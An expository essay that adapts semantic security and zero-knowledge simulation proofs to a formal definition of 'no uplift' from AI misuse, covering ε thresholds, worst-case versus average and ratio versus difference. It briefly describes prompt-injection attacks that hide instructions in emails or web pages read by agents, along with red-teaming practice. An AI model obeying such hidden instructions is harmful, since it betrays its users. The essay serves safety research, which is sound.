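# Defining "no uplift" by simulation: what semantic security offers to the question of AI misuse

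## What does "no uplift" mean, and how does cryptography define learning nothing?

In AI safety, *uplift* is the increase in what a person can do towards a harmful goal when they add an AI to the resources they already have. AI companies watch for it mostly in connection with weapons and cyberattacks, and researchers try to measure it by experiment. Cryptographers, who study secure communication, faced a similar problem in the early 1980s, when they needed to define what it means for an eavesdropper to gain nothing from a coded message. They decided that the eavesdropper gains nothing if a stand-in who never received the message, called the *simulator*, could have done about as well. A definition of "no uplift" can follow the same pattern, with the AI in place of the coded message. No published work appears to state such a definition in full, so applying these ideas from encryption to AI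 misuse rests on argument, without a theorem to support it.

A user with a harmful project in mind might ask an AI system how to keep a cell culture free of contamination and get a clear, correct answer. We can't tell from the answer alone whether it made the project more feasible than a library would have. If every introductory manual contains the same advice and the user would have found it in an afternoon, the AI only saved them that time. But if the user had been stuck for months with no idea what to look up, the project might have failed without the AI's answer.

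### Uplift as a comparison of two worlds

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable. Suppose a person has search engines, books, colleagues, money, time and the AI. In a second scenario, the same person has all of these except the AI. Uplift is the difference between what they achieve with the AI and what they achieve without it. People disagree about which other resources to include, but whichever they choose, the comparison is still between having the AI and not having it.

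Much current safety testing examines only the world with the AI, and only a small part of it. Developers run a model against a fixed set of questions or ask specialists to rate its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a Google evaluation in which domain experts judged whether two Gemini systems could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In red-teaming, testers try to get dangerous output from a model. They usually stop when the output appears, so it remains unknown whether anybody could act on it or could have got just as far with a web search.

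Labelling each output as harmful or harmless can therefore overstate or understate uplift. An alarming paragraph adds nothing if it repeats what is in an encyclopedia. A dozen bland answers about storage, equipment and record-keeping may add a good deal if together they keep a project from failing. The right label also depends on the user, since an answer that is worthless to a trained microbiologist can be decisive for a novice. Filtering outputs may still be sensible policy, but a filter checks only the text and does not account for the person, their goal and the alternatives available to them, all of which affect uplift.

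Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring the gap as the ratio of performance with the AI to performance without it, where people without the AI still have web search and the other usual tools. If 2 people in 100 succeed unaided and 10 in 100 succeed with the AI, the ratio is 5. If nobody succeeds unaided and somebody does with the AI, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability. Cryptographers make the same comparison but subtract, and the choice matters when success is rare. A rise from one in a million to five in a million also has a ratio of 5, but the difference is four in a million. For a catastrophic harm, either figure could be the more important one.

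Stating that the gap is nil is awkward, because a user who learned nothing harmful from the AI may have known harmful things already and may state them afterwards. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on simulation proofs, describes the same problem with encryption. A definition of security cannot require that an eavesdropper with the ciphertext (the scrambled message) be unable to output any information about the original, because the eavesdropper may already know that the original is English text, and no cipher can change that. Comparing the eavesdropper with someone who has the same prior knowledge but no ciphertext solves the problem, because the prior knowledge cancels out.

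### Semantic security

Public-key encryption lets anyone turn a message into a ciphertext, but only the holder of a secret key can recover the message. Early schemes relied on functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) aimed for a stricter standard, under which an adversary who has the ciphertext and knows the encryption algorithm should learn nothing about the message.

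The journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984), gives two reasons why a function that is hard to reverse falls short of this. First, real messages have structure, so a function that is hard to reverse on random numbers might be easy to reverse on English sentences. Second, an eavesdropper who cannot recover the whole message may still recover part of it. The paper's example is a card game played over the telephone, which is ruined if the cipher reveals a card's colour, even if the exact card stays hidden. Any scheme that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext has a further weakness, because an eavesdropper can encrypt a guess and compare the result with the ciphertext.

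Their remedy was to make encryption random, one bit at a time. The receiver picks two large primes and publishes their product *n*, along with a suitable number *y* that is not a square modulo *n*, meaning that no *x*² leaves remainder *y* when divided by *n*. To send a 0, the sender picks a random *x* and transmits the remainder of *x*² on division by *n*. To send a 1, the sender transmits the remainder of *y* times *x*² instead. With the toy primes 7 and 11, *n* is 77 and *y* can be 6. A 0 sent with *x* = 10 becomes 23, a 1 sent with *x* = 2 becomes 24, and the same 1 sent with *x* = 3 becomes 54. Someone who knows the primes can quickly test which of these are squares modulo *n*. For large *n*, nobody knows an efficient way to do this without the primes, and the scheme's security depends on the assumption that none exists.

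Goldwasser and Micali defined *semantic security* by comparing two guessing games. In the first, an adversary who knows only how likely each message is must guess some feature of the message, such as its first letter or whether it mentions a bank. The best strategy is to guess the most probable value every time. In the second, the adversary studies the encryption algorithm, chooses the feature, receives the ciphertext and then guesses. A scheme is semantically secure if the adversary cannot do noticeably better in the second game than in the first. The feature can be any function of the message, even one that no computer can calculate.

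Semantic security limits how much seeing the ciphertext can improve an adversary's chance of success over what it would be otherwise. If a message is "yes" with probability 70 per cent and "no" with probability 30 per cent, an eavesdropper who always guesses "yes" is right 70 per cent of the time, and even the best cipher cannot lower that figure. By analogy, an AI could offer no uplift to a person who goes on to cause terrible harm, provided they would have caused it anyway.

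Lindell gives the later textbook form, in which an actual algorithm takes the place of the best blind guess. Write *A* for the adversary, *S* for the simulator, *X* for the message, *f*(*X*) for the feature to guess and *z* for the background information, which may itself depend on the message (perhaps the sender used the same text elsewhere). An encryption scheme is semantically secure if for every feasible *A* there is a feasible *S* such that, for every distribution of messages, every feature *f*, every kind of background information *z* and every positive polynomial *p*,

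Pr[*A*(ciphertext of *X*, length of *X*, *z*) = *f*(*X*)] < Pr[*S*(length of *X*, *z*) = *f*(*X*)] + 1/*p*(*n*)

once *n* is large enough. Here *n* is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key. The simulator gets the length of the message because encryption does not normally hide it. Goldwasser and Micali had avoided the issue by assuming that all messages have the same length.

In cryptography, an algorithm is *feasible* if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³. At *n* = 128, *n*³ is about two million steps, while trying every 128-bit key takes about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A quantity is *negligible* if it eventually falls below 1/*p*(*n*) for every positive polynomial *p*. The function 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/*n*¹⁰ is not, because an attacker with that chance of success can expect to succeed after about *n*¹⁰ attempts, which is a feasible number. So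 the definition tolerates a gap between adversary and simulator only if feasible repetition cannot make it large enough to matter.

The simulator *S* may depend on *A*, but it must be chosen before the message is drawn. If someone could choose *S* afterward, they could write the answer into its code, and every scheme would pass, including one that sends the message in plain text.

### Why the simulator is easy to build

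It may seem odd that anybody could prove such a thing. The simulator must match the adversary for every possible adversary, and its builder has no idea how a given adversary works or even which feature it is trying to guess. Lindell shows that the simulator does not need to know. It proceeds as follows:

1. It generates an encryption key of its own.
2. It encrypts a dummy message, a string of zeros as long as the real one.
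3. It runs the adversary on the dummy ciphertext, together with the length and the background information, and outputs whatever the adversary outputs.

The adversary now has an encryption of zeros instead of the real message. If it does about as well anyway, the simulator has matched it and the proof is complete. If it does noticeably worse, we can use its performance as a test to distinguish encryptions of the real message from encryptions of zeros, which a good cipher rules out. For a cipher that combines the message with the output of a pseudorandom generator (a program that stretches a short random key into a long random-looking string), the test would also distinguish the generator's output from true randomness, which contradicts the assumption that the generator is sound.

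The simulator in this argument has no skill of its own. It runs the adversary, so it has whatever knowledge the adversary has, such as a knowledge of English or a huge table of likely messages. It lacks only the real ciphertext, so it gives the adversary an encryption of zeros instead.

The proof relies on the claim that nobody can feasibly tell an encryption of one message from an encryption of another of the same length. This property, called *ciphertext indistinguishability*, is itself a definition of security. Goldwasser and Micali called it polynomial security. In their version, one efficient algorithm searches for two messages whose ciphertexts can be told apart, and another tries to determine which of the two a given ciphertext contains. The scheme is secure if no such pair of algorithms succeeds.

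They proved that indistinguishability implies semantic security. If how often an eavesdropper made each guess did not depend on the message, it could be right no more often than someone who always names the most probable value. An eavesdropper who does better than that must therefore guess with different frequencies on some pairs of messages, and sampling will find such a pair.

One example shows the converse. Suppose an adversary can tell encryptions of "attack" from encryptions of "defend". The sender picks one of these two six-letter words by a fair coin flip, and the feature to guess is which word was sent. The adversary guesses right more than half the time, but the simulator, given only the message's length, is right half the time, so semantic security fails. The two definitions are therefore equivalent, and cryptographers mostly work with indistinguishability because it is easier to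 check. The equivalence was not obvious at first. *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (Sloan, 1986) described the formal definitions then available, two from Goldwasser and Micali and one from Andrew Yao, as very different from one another.

Indistinguishability also makes it easier to see how a scheme's security depends on a specific hard problem. Goldwasser and Micali prove that their scheme has this property using what they call a sampling walk. They suppose that an eavesdropper can tell the encryptions of two messages apart, then change one message into the other, one bit at a time. Since the eavesdropper behaves differently at the two ends, at least one single-bit change must affect its behaviour. If the messages are 1,000 bits long and the overall difference is 10 percentage points, at least one change must make a difference of a hundredth of a percentage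 point or more. But an algorithm that reacts to one encrypted bit can do better than chance at telling squares from non-squares modulo *n*, which by assumption no feasible algorithm can do.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

The eavesdropper in the 1984 definition of semantic security only listens and computes, whereas a person who consults an AI asks questions and chooses the next one in light of the last answer. The *zero-knowledge proof*, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, is closer to that situation. A *prover* exchanges messages with a *verifier* and tries to convince it that a statement is true without giving it anything else of use. The verifier may cheat, and may choose each message to extract as much as possible.

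Such a protocol must meet three requirements. If the statement is true and both parties follow the rules, the verifier accepts. If the statement is false, no prover can make the verifier accept except with negligible probability, a property cryptographers call *soundness*. For every efficient verifier, honest or not, there must be an efficient simulator that, given only the statement, produces an output that no feasible test can distinguish from what the verifier gets from the real conversation. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson restate this definition in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* and illustrate it with a problem about graphs.

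A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. The path 1–2–3–4 and the path 2–4–1–3 are isomorphic, since renaming 1 as 2, 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 3 turns the first into the second. For large graphs a renaming can be very hard to find. Suppose two large graphs G₀ and G₁ are public, and the prover knows a renaming φ that turns G₀ into G₁. The prover could convince the verifier by sending φ, but then the verifier would have φ. The protocol of Goldreich and colleagues avoids this by repeating one round many times:

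1. The prover renames the points of G₁ at random, by a renaming π, and sends the verifier the resulting graph H.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks to see how H arises either from G₀ or from G₁.
3. If the verifier asked about G₁, the prover sends π. If the verifier asked about G₀, the prover sends the combined renaming, first φ and then π.
4. The verifier checks that the renaming works, and rejects the proof if it does not.

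A prover who knows φ passes every time. If G₀ and G₁ are not isomorphic, H cannot be isomorphic to both, so at least one of the two questions has no correct answer, and the prover fails each round with probability at least one half. A cheating prover therefore has at most a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing 20 rounds. The published protocol uses as many rounds as the graphs have lines, so a cheating prover has almost no chance of passing when the graphs are large.

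An honest verifier clearly learns little from this. In each round it receives a random renaming of one of the public graphs, which it could have made itself. It never receives both renamings for the same H, because together they would reveal φ. A dishonest verifier, however, need not toss a coin. It might compute its question from H, hoping that the answers to carefully chosen questions reveal more than the answers to random ones. Goldreich and colleagues warn against relying on intuition here, since nobody has a good grasp of all the ways a program might deviate from the rules, and they build a simulator instead.

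The simulator has the two graphs and a copy of the verifier's program, but not φ. It chooses the program's random bits once and keeps them fixed. For each round, it guesses which graph the program will ask about, makes H by randomly renaming that graph, and gives H to the program. If the guess is right, the simulator can answer, and it records the exchange. Otherwise, it discards the attempt, returns the program to its state at the start of the round, and tries again with a new guess and a new H.

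Because G₀ and G₁ are isomorphic, a random renaming of one looks exactly like a random renaming of the other. H therefore gives no information about the guess, so the verifier's question matches the guess with probability one half, however the verifier chooses it. The simulator needs two attempts a round on average, or about forty for a 20-round conversation. The record it produces has exactly the same probability distribution as a real conversation, even if the verifier chooses its questions deviously. Whatever the verifier could do after talking to the prover, it could have done after running the simulator. A transcript of the protocol is therefore no proof to anyone else, since anyone could have forged it.

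### Rewinding

Cryptographers call the return to an earlier state *rewinding*. Lindell compares it to restoring a snapshot of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. The machine then continues from the saved state, with no record of the failed attempt.

The simulator can produce a convincing conversation without knowing φ, but a cheating prover cannot, because it faces a live verifier and has one chance at each question. It cannot take back H after hearing a question it is unable to answer. The simulator can, because it runs the verifier's program itself. The verifier could do the same with its own program, and this is enough for the definition, which concerns what the verifier could have obtained alone.

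The technique applies far beyond this puzzle. Goldreich and colleagues proved that, if secure encryption exists, every statement with a short and efficiently checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof. Their method uses the problem of colouring the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In each round the prover shuffles the colours, seals the colour of every point in a digital envelope, and opens the two envelopes at the ends of whichever line the verifier picks. The verifier sees only two different random colours. The simulator guesses the line, puts two different colours at its ends and zeros in every other envelope, and rewinds when the verifier picks another line. With 500 lines it needs about 500 attempts a round. Like the dummy message in the encryption proof, the zeros can be nonsense because nobody will be able to look inside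 the sealed envelopes.

The definition requires only that a simulator exist for each verifier, not that there be a method for finding it. Goldreich and colleagues point this out and add that all the proofs known at the time did construct the simulator. Both simulators above come with a method for building them from any adversary's program.

### Background information and repeated use

The original definition of zero-knowledge compared a verifier and a simulator who both start with only the statement. It did not account for the other information that real verifiers already have. Goldreich and Oren (1994), in *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, observe that a zero-knowledge proof is usually one step in a longer protocol, and that a cheating verifier will base its messages on what it learned in earlier steps.

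Under the original definition of zero-knowledge, a protocol that yields nothing when run once can yield something when run a second time. *Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proofs with Efficient Provers* (Birrell and Vadhan, 2009) recounts an example found by Oded Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk. A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose a prover with unlimited computing power reveals its secret to anyone who sends a certain kind of password, and gives a password to anyone who arrives without one. No efficient program can find such a password or tell it from random noise. After one run, the verifier holds a string that looks like noise, which a simulator can match by producing actual noise. In the second run, the verifier sends the string back and receives the secret.

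Goldreich and Oren closed the gap by giving the verifier and the simulator the same additional input, which cryptographers call *auxiliary input*. The simulator must succeed whatever that input contains. In the example, the verifier might have a valid password as auxiliary input and use it to extract the secret in one run. The simulator has the same password but no prover to send it to, so it cannot produce the secret. The protocol therefore fails the new test even if it is run only once.

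The simulator and the adversary must start with the same information. If the adversary had more, its prior knowledge would count as leakage from the protocol, and secure protocols would fail the definition. If the simulator had more, leaky protocols would pass, because the simulator could use its extra information to reproduce what the adversary had learned from the prover.

With equal background information, Goldreich and Oren could prove that zero-knowledge survives repetition. In a series of protocols that are each zero-knowledge in the stronger sense, the record of each conversation becomes background information for the next. A simulator for the whole series runs the individual simulators in order and passes each one's record to the next. To check that the result is convincing, we replace real conversations with simulated ones one at a time, as the sampling walk did with bits. If an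 all-real series looked different from an all-simulated one, the difference would have to show up at one of these replacements. The simulator for that stage would then have failed on some particular piece of background information, which the stronger definition rules out.

The theorem covers only conversations that follow one another, and Goldreich and Oren note that the corresponding claim for protocols run side by side is false. But the original definition is not always as fragile as the password example suggests. Birrell and Vadhan show that when the honest prover has to be efficient, plain zero-knowledge still holds under any constant number of repetitions on the same statement.

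The same treatment of prior knowledge applies to AI misuse, though only by analogy. A person who consults an AI on Tuesday may already have its answers from Monday. If a test of Tuesday's conversation withheld those answers from the simulator alone, it would wrongly attribute Monday's help to Tuesday's conversation. If it withheld them from both the person and the simulator, it would miss answers that are useless individually but dangerous together.

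### What makes these simulators possible

Both simulators can be simple because of how cryptographers set up the problem. A definition of "no uplift" in the same form would need replacements for the parts of that set-up it lacks.

The secret is a well-defined string. An encrypted message has a length and a fixed sequence of bits, so the simulator can replace it with a string of zeros and leave everything else unchanged. Success is also exactly defined, because *f*(*X*) has a definite value to compare with the guess. In the graph protocol, the secret is a renaming, which can also be written down, and the simulator can omit it while keeping the two public graphs.

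The simulator is also fixed before the secret. In semantic security, the simulator can depend on the adversary's program, but the message is drawn afterward. In zero-knowledge, a single simulator for a given verifier has to work for every true statement of the relevant kind and for all background information. The answer therefore can't be written into the simulator. A fact about the world, such as the conditions under which a microbe grows, is already settled when the simulator is specified, so it could be written in.

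Lastly, the adversary is a program, so whoever holds it can run it again. The encryption simulator runs it on an encryption of zeros. The graph simulator reruns it from the same state until a guess is correct. But a person can't return to their state before reading an AI's answer, so experiments on uplift have to compare different people, or the same people on different tasks.

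## How could "no uplift" be written as a simulation-based definition?

Security papers about AI already use simulators to show that a system keeps somebody's data private. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026), a server runs a language model on a prompt that the user has encrypted, and a simulator that never receives the prompt can reproduce what the server sees. The simulator in *NanoZK* (2026) works without the model's weights, and the one in *AgentCrypt* (2025) can access only the database entries that the adversary is permitted to see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses a simulator to protect a model's private state. But an AI could keep all of this information private and still teach someone how to make a nerve agent.

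No published work appears to apply the same test to misuse, although several definitions come close. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse uplift as the share of malicious tasks that an attacker completes with a strong, guarded model, minus the share that a weak model without safeguards completes when asked directly. This definition compares two worlds, but for one attack and one baseline at a time, whereas a cryptographic definition covers every feasible adversary.

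*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) gives a security definition that covers every efficient adversary. The adversary tries to get a response that breaks a rule about which responses are correct, useful and harmless. The system is secure if the adversary's success rate is at most ε above the rate of bad responses the system may give when nobody attacks it. Both rates are for people who have the AI, so the definition doesn't measure whether a bad response adds anything to what they could find in a library.

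*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies attackers who hide instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. It compares this agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys hidden instructions. The agent is secure if it leaks only what the reference agent would also leak. The reference agent has a role much like the simulator's, but it is still an AI agent, and the definition protects the user's data.

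*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) addresses harmful knowledge directly by limiting how much a questioner's confidence in forbidden answers can rise over *k* questions, whatever they ask and whatever they believed beforehand. But the limit covers only the questioner's beliefs, so it doesn't account for whether they could act on the answer or could have found it elsewhere.

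The closest match to a definition of "no uplift" comes from copyright law. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) compares a person who uses a generative model with the same person in a "clean room", where the model was trained without a particular copyrighted work or anything derived from it. The model protects its users if everyone who would copy with probability at most β in the clean room copies with probability at most κ in reality. If we replace copying with completing a harmful task, and the clean room with a world without the AI, we have most of a definition of "no uplift".

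### The candidate definition

Let *M* be the AI service as deployed, with its refusals, filters and account bans. The same model without these safeguards counts as a different *M* and may get a different result. The baseline resources *B* are everything people can use without *M*. An adversary *A* is a person, team or program with access to both *M* and *B*, while a simulator *S* has only *B*. Both start with the same background information *z*, which might include lecture notes, records of a half-finished project or earlier answers from *M*. *T* is a list of harmful tasks, and each task *t* comes with a test of success.

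The service *M* gives no uplift, up to a success gap ε and a resource overhead *c*, if for every *A* there is an *S*, spending at most *c* times what *A* spends, such that for every *t* in *T* and every *z*,

Pr[*A* with *M* and *B* succeeds at *t*] ≤ Pr[*S* with *B* succeeds at *t*] + ε

An AI provides no uplift if, for any harm someone can do with it, someone with the same starting knowledge could do the same harm almost as often without it, with at most *c* times the effort.

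The order of the parts, the shared *z* and the additive gap all follow the textbook form of semantic security. The comparison of a real user with a counterfactual one is similar to Cohen's. Cryptographers often require only that the simulator be feasible, but some state the resources it needs, as *Static Bootstrap Placement* does. Here, *c* serves the same purpose.

Suppose the task is to open a certain model of safe. *A* has read the owner's manual, works with the AI for a week and succeeds 35 per cent of the time. With *c* = 2, the stand-in has read the same manual and gets two weeks and a search engine. If the stand-in succeeds 33 per cent of the time and ε is 3 percentage points, the inequality holds for this task and this background. If no stand-in succeeds more than 20 per cent of the time, the AI gives uplift, even if each of its answers looks harmless.

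The test of success does not have to be a program. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can implement their rule for acceptable responses, and Cohen defers to the law on when two works are substantially similar. For a physical task, the test may be whether the safe opens. Testing the outcome avoids labelling each answer as harmful or harmless, which was found unreliable in the previous section.

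### Matching success or matching the conversation

The candidate definition compares how often two people succeed. Zero-knowledge proofs satisfy a stricter condition, which applies to the conversations themselves. *Knowledge and Security* (2013) explains that the verifier could have generated these conversations alone. For an AI service, the equivalent would be that someone without *M* could produce realistic records of questions and answers.

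Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, give a precise version for protocols that check an AI's output without revealing the confidential data behind it. A simulator must reproduce everything the verifier sees, up to an error δ. This error is the statistical distance between the real and simulated distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If the word "acid" appears in 30 per cent of real conversations and δ is 2 percentage points, it must appear in 28 to 32 per cent of simulated ones. The same limit applies to every other event, including those nobody has thought to check.

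An AI that meets the conversation-based condition also meets the success-based one. Chiesa and colleagues prove a similar lemma, that a conversation that can be simulated gives the verifier hardly any help in finding the secret. The argument carries over to misuse with little change. *S* produces a fake conversation and gives it to *A*, who carries on from there. Whether *A* then succeeds depends on the conversation, so the probability of success changes by at most δ. The total work is the work of faking the conversation plus *A*'s own. If *A*'s project takes ten days and faking the conversation takes another five, the inequality holds with ε = δ and *c* = 1.5.

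The lemma assumes that the adversary starts work only after the conversation has ended. To apply the argument to someone who alternates between the AI and the laboratory bench, we must also assume that a simulator can answer each question as it comes.

The converse is false. Suppose a user gives *M* a payroll program with an obscure bug. *M* repairs it 90 per cent of the time, while nobody with the baseline resources and the permitted effort manages more than 30 per cent. The probability that the repaired program works then differs by at least 60 percentage points between real and simulated conversations, so the service fails the conversation-based condition for any δ below 0.6. Yet a working payroll program may bring nobody closer to a weapon, in which case the success-based inequality is unaffected.

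The same reasoning applies to any task whose result can be checked. If an answer from *M* passes the check with probability *p*, and the best anyone can do without *M* is *q*, then δ must be at least *p* − *q*. An AI that met the conversation-based condition with δ = 0.01 could beat the baseline by at most one percentage point on any such task, harmful or harmless, though it could still save users time, by up to a factor of *c*. Even an answer anyone could look up might fail the condition, since the simulator would have to match how often *M* uses each wording.

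Zero-knowledge proofs can meet the stricter condition because the verifier is meant to learn only that the statement is true, whereas people consult an AI to learn things they don't know. With encryption, matching guesses and matching ciphertexts are equivalent because every feature of the message is secret. The two conditions are not equivalent for an AI service because only some tasks are harmful.

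The success-based definition keeps only the events in which somebody completes a task in *T*. Glukhov and colleagues similarly count growing confidence in forbidden answers but not in permitted ones. The drawback is that somebody has to list the tasks in *T*, and the guarantee doesn't cover any task missing from the list. A conversation-based guarantee would also cover harms that nobody foresaw.

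### One simulator or many

The definition has one *S* for each adversary, and that *S* has to work for every task and all background information. This is the usual order of quantifiers in cryptography, and *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security* (2025) uses it.

A stronger version would use a single *S* for all adversaries. Chiesa and colleagues use one simulator that runs whatever verifier it is given and rewinds it when necessary. For misuse, a universal simulator might take any adversary, disconnect it from *M* and pass its questions to a search engine instead. If this worked for every adversary, we would know that the AI adds nothing because a search engine can replace it. But questions written for a chatbot may make poor search queries, so the universal simulator could fail even where a person who adapted to the search engine would do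 just as well.

Cohen allows no adaptation, since the user in the clean room is the same algorithm as the user in the real world. That suits copyright, where the question is whether this particular user is to blame, but it would be too strict for uplift. A program that forwards a question to *M* and prints the reply would print nothing without *M*, so it would appear to gain from the AI on every task. A nearly identical program that forwards the question to a search engine might do equally well, and the definition should let us compare against it.

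If we allow a different *S* for each combination of adversary and background information, the definition becomes too weak. Suppose a project can get stuck in 1,000 different ways, each with its own remedy, and that *M* contains all the remedies while *B* contains none. The background information *z* records where a given person is stuck. If *S* may depend on *z*, we can pick a simulator that contains remedy 412 for someone stuck at point 412, and a different one for someone stuck at point 413. Each simulator needs only one remedy, so *M* passes even though it gives the right remedy to everyone who asks. If we must choose *S* before *z*, a single *S* has to handle all 1,000 cases. A large enough *S* could still have every remedy written into it, so the definition also needs a limit on what information *S* may contain in advance.

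Cohen uses the same principle to identify models he calls tainted. A training method is tainted if one fixed user can copy works from any training dataset, given only the uncopyrightable ideas in a work. Since the user is fixed before the dataset is chosen, it can't have known the works already, so their text must have come from the model.

### The worst case or the average

The candidate definition has to hold for every adversary and all background information, so it fails if even one person gains more than ε. An alternative is to average the gain over a population of likely attackers. Suppose that 990 people out of 1,000 gain nothing from the AI and the other ten each become 50 percentage points more likely to succeed. The average gain is half a percentage point. If ε is 1 percentage point, the AI meets the averaged definition but not the candidate definition, because ten people each gain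 50 points.

Vaccaro and colleagues note that studies of ordinary human-AI collaboration measure average improvement for typical users, while misuse research focuses on the worst case involving determined bad actors. The people who gain most may also be the most likely to attempt misuse. An average over the general public would give them too little weight, and nobody has a list of would-be attackers that could be used to correct the weights.

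Gains and losses can also cancel in an average. If the AI misleads 500 people, making each one percentage point less likely to succeed, and helps ten others by 50 points each, the expected number of successful attacks falls by five in the first group and rises by five in the second, so the average change is zero. That average is enough for someone who only wants to know the expected number of successful attacks, but it hides an increase in expected harm if the ten are attempting something far worse than the 500.

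The worst case has its own difficulty because "every *z*" includes very unusual people. Someone may have completed all but one step of a project, and even a textbook fact might be decisive for them if they could not find it any other way. The inequality is easy to satisfy for a state weapons laboratory that would succeed anyway or for someone who would fail even with help, and hardest to satisfy for people between these extremes.

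A compromise is to state which backgrounds count and take the worst case among them. Glukhov and colleagues do this by taking the largest leakage over a specified collection of prior beliefs. For misuse, the collection might include groups such as novices, biology graduates and small teams with a laboratory. The definition would average within each group and have to hold for every group. It would miss an exceptional individual inside a group, but it would catch a large gain in one small group even if most people gained nothing.

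### Difference or ratio

The inequality uses the difference between the two probabilities, while Vaccaro and colleagues use their ratio. Suppose that 10,000 people attempt the same attack, and that the AI raises each one's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. The expected number of successes rises from 10 to 50. The difference is 0.4 percentage points, so the AI counts as giving no uplift if ε is 1 per cent. But the ratio is 5, which makes the AI a serious concern by that measure. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect.

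The trouble lies in the choice of ε. A gap of 1 per cent sounds small, but it allows 100 additional successes among 10,000 attackers, which is ten times as many as there were without the AI. To find a suitable value, let *N* be the number of attackers. If none of them gains more than ε, the expected number of additional successes is at most *N* × ε, whether or not the attempts are independent. Let *L* be the harm from one success and *D* the most additional harm that society will accept. Then *N* × ε × *L* must be no larger than *D*, which gives

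ε ≤ *D* / (*N* × *L*)

The permitted gap therefore shrinks in proportion to both the number of attackers and the size of the harm. The following values allow one additional expected death in total:

| Attackers (*N*) | Deaths per success (*L*) | Largest permitted ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 in a million |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

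If each attacker can make several independent attempts, *N* should count attempts instead of people. Cryptographers face the same requirement, but they can usually lengthen the key until the gap is small enough. An AI developer has no comparable setting, so they have to choose ε by judging how much harm is tolerable. Cohen leaves a similar choice to the user. In his examples, Stephen King writing his next bestseller might accept a one-in-a-billion risk of copying, while someone writing a wedding toast might accept one in ten.

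With ε chosen in this way, the difference gives the right result in the example. If each success kills one person, ε is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 per cent, and a rise of 0.4 percentage points is 40 times ε.

A ratio can cause false alarms when success is extremely rare. In the previous section's example, the rise from one in a million to five in a million would give 10,000 attackers only 0.04 more successes in total, on average, and a rise from zero to one in a trillion would count as a new capability. Glukhov and colleagues noticed the same problem when measuring belief. An adversary whose confidence in the right answer goes from 0.1 to 0.9 has the same ratio as one whose confidence goes from 0.001 to 0.009, although only the first is likely to act on it. They therefore multiply the logarithm of the ratio by the final confidence, which makes the first case count 100 times as much as the second.

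Ratios also appear in near access-freeness, a criterion for copyright protection that Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed and Cohen analyses. For a single prompt, the model may be at most 2^*k* times as likely to copy a work as a "safe" model trained without that work. With *k* = 1, the probability can double. This limit gives little protection if the safe model is already fairly likely to copy the work, and very strict protection if it almost never does.

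A ratio is still useful when nobody knows how many people are trying. If ten attacks succeed each year and a trial shows that an AI would multiply the chance of success by 5, we can predict 40 more a year without knowing whether the ten came from 1,000 attempts or 100,000. To get the same prediction from a difference, we would need to know the number of attempts. But using the ratio this way requires a record of past successes, which may not exist for the catastrophes that cause the most concern.

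Cohen's definition uses two thresholds rather than a difference or a ratio. Applied to misuse, it would mean that anyone whose chance of success without the AI is at most β must stay below κ with it. With β at 0.1 per cent and κ at 0.2 per cent, the AI in the example fails, because it raises people's chance of success to 0.5 per cent. But the rule doesn't limit help for people who start above β, so a competent group could go from 5 to 60 per cent without violating it. That exemption makes sense in copyright, since such a user was likely to copy anyway and bears the blame. For misuse, the difference is the better choice because competent groups may be the most worrying, provided that ε reflects the number of attackers and the harm they could do.

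### Two boundary cases

An AI that refuses every request satisfies the definition. *S* can run *A* and answer each question with the same refusal, which gives ε = 0 with almost no additional computation. The refusing AI even meets the conversation-based condition.

Dongol reports the same effect for prompt injection. A monitor that blocks everything an agent tries to do makes the agent secure by definition, so someone has to check separately whether the agent still completes its tasks. Security definitions normally need a separate check like this. An encryption scheme that transmits only zeros reveals nothing about the message, and cryptographers exclude it by also requiring that the receiver can recover the message. Villa and colleagues similarly pair their security condition with one they call completeness, which concerns how often the system responds acceptably when nobody is attacking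 it. A definition of "no uplift" also needs a second condition, because it doesn't cover whether the AI is useful.

In the other case, an AI prints a dangerous recipe on request, but the same recipe is on the first page of results for an obvious search. The stand-in types the search, finds the recipe and proceeds just as *A* would, so the AI passes with a *c* barely above 1.

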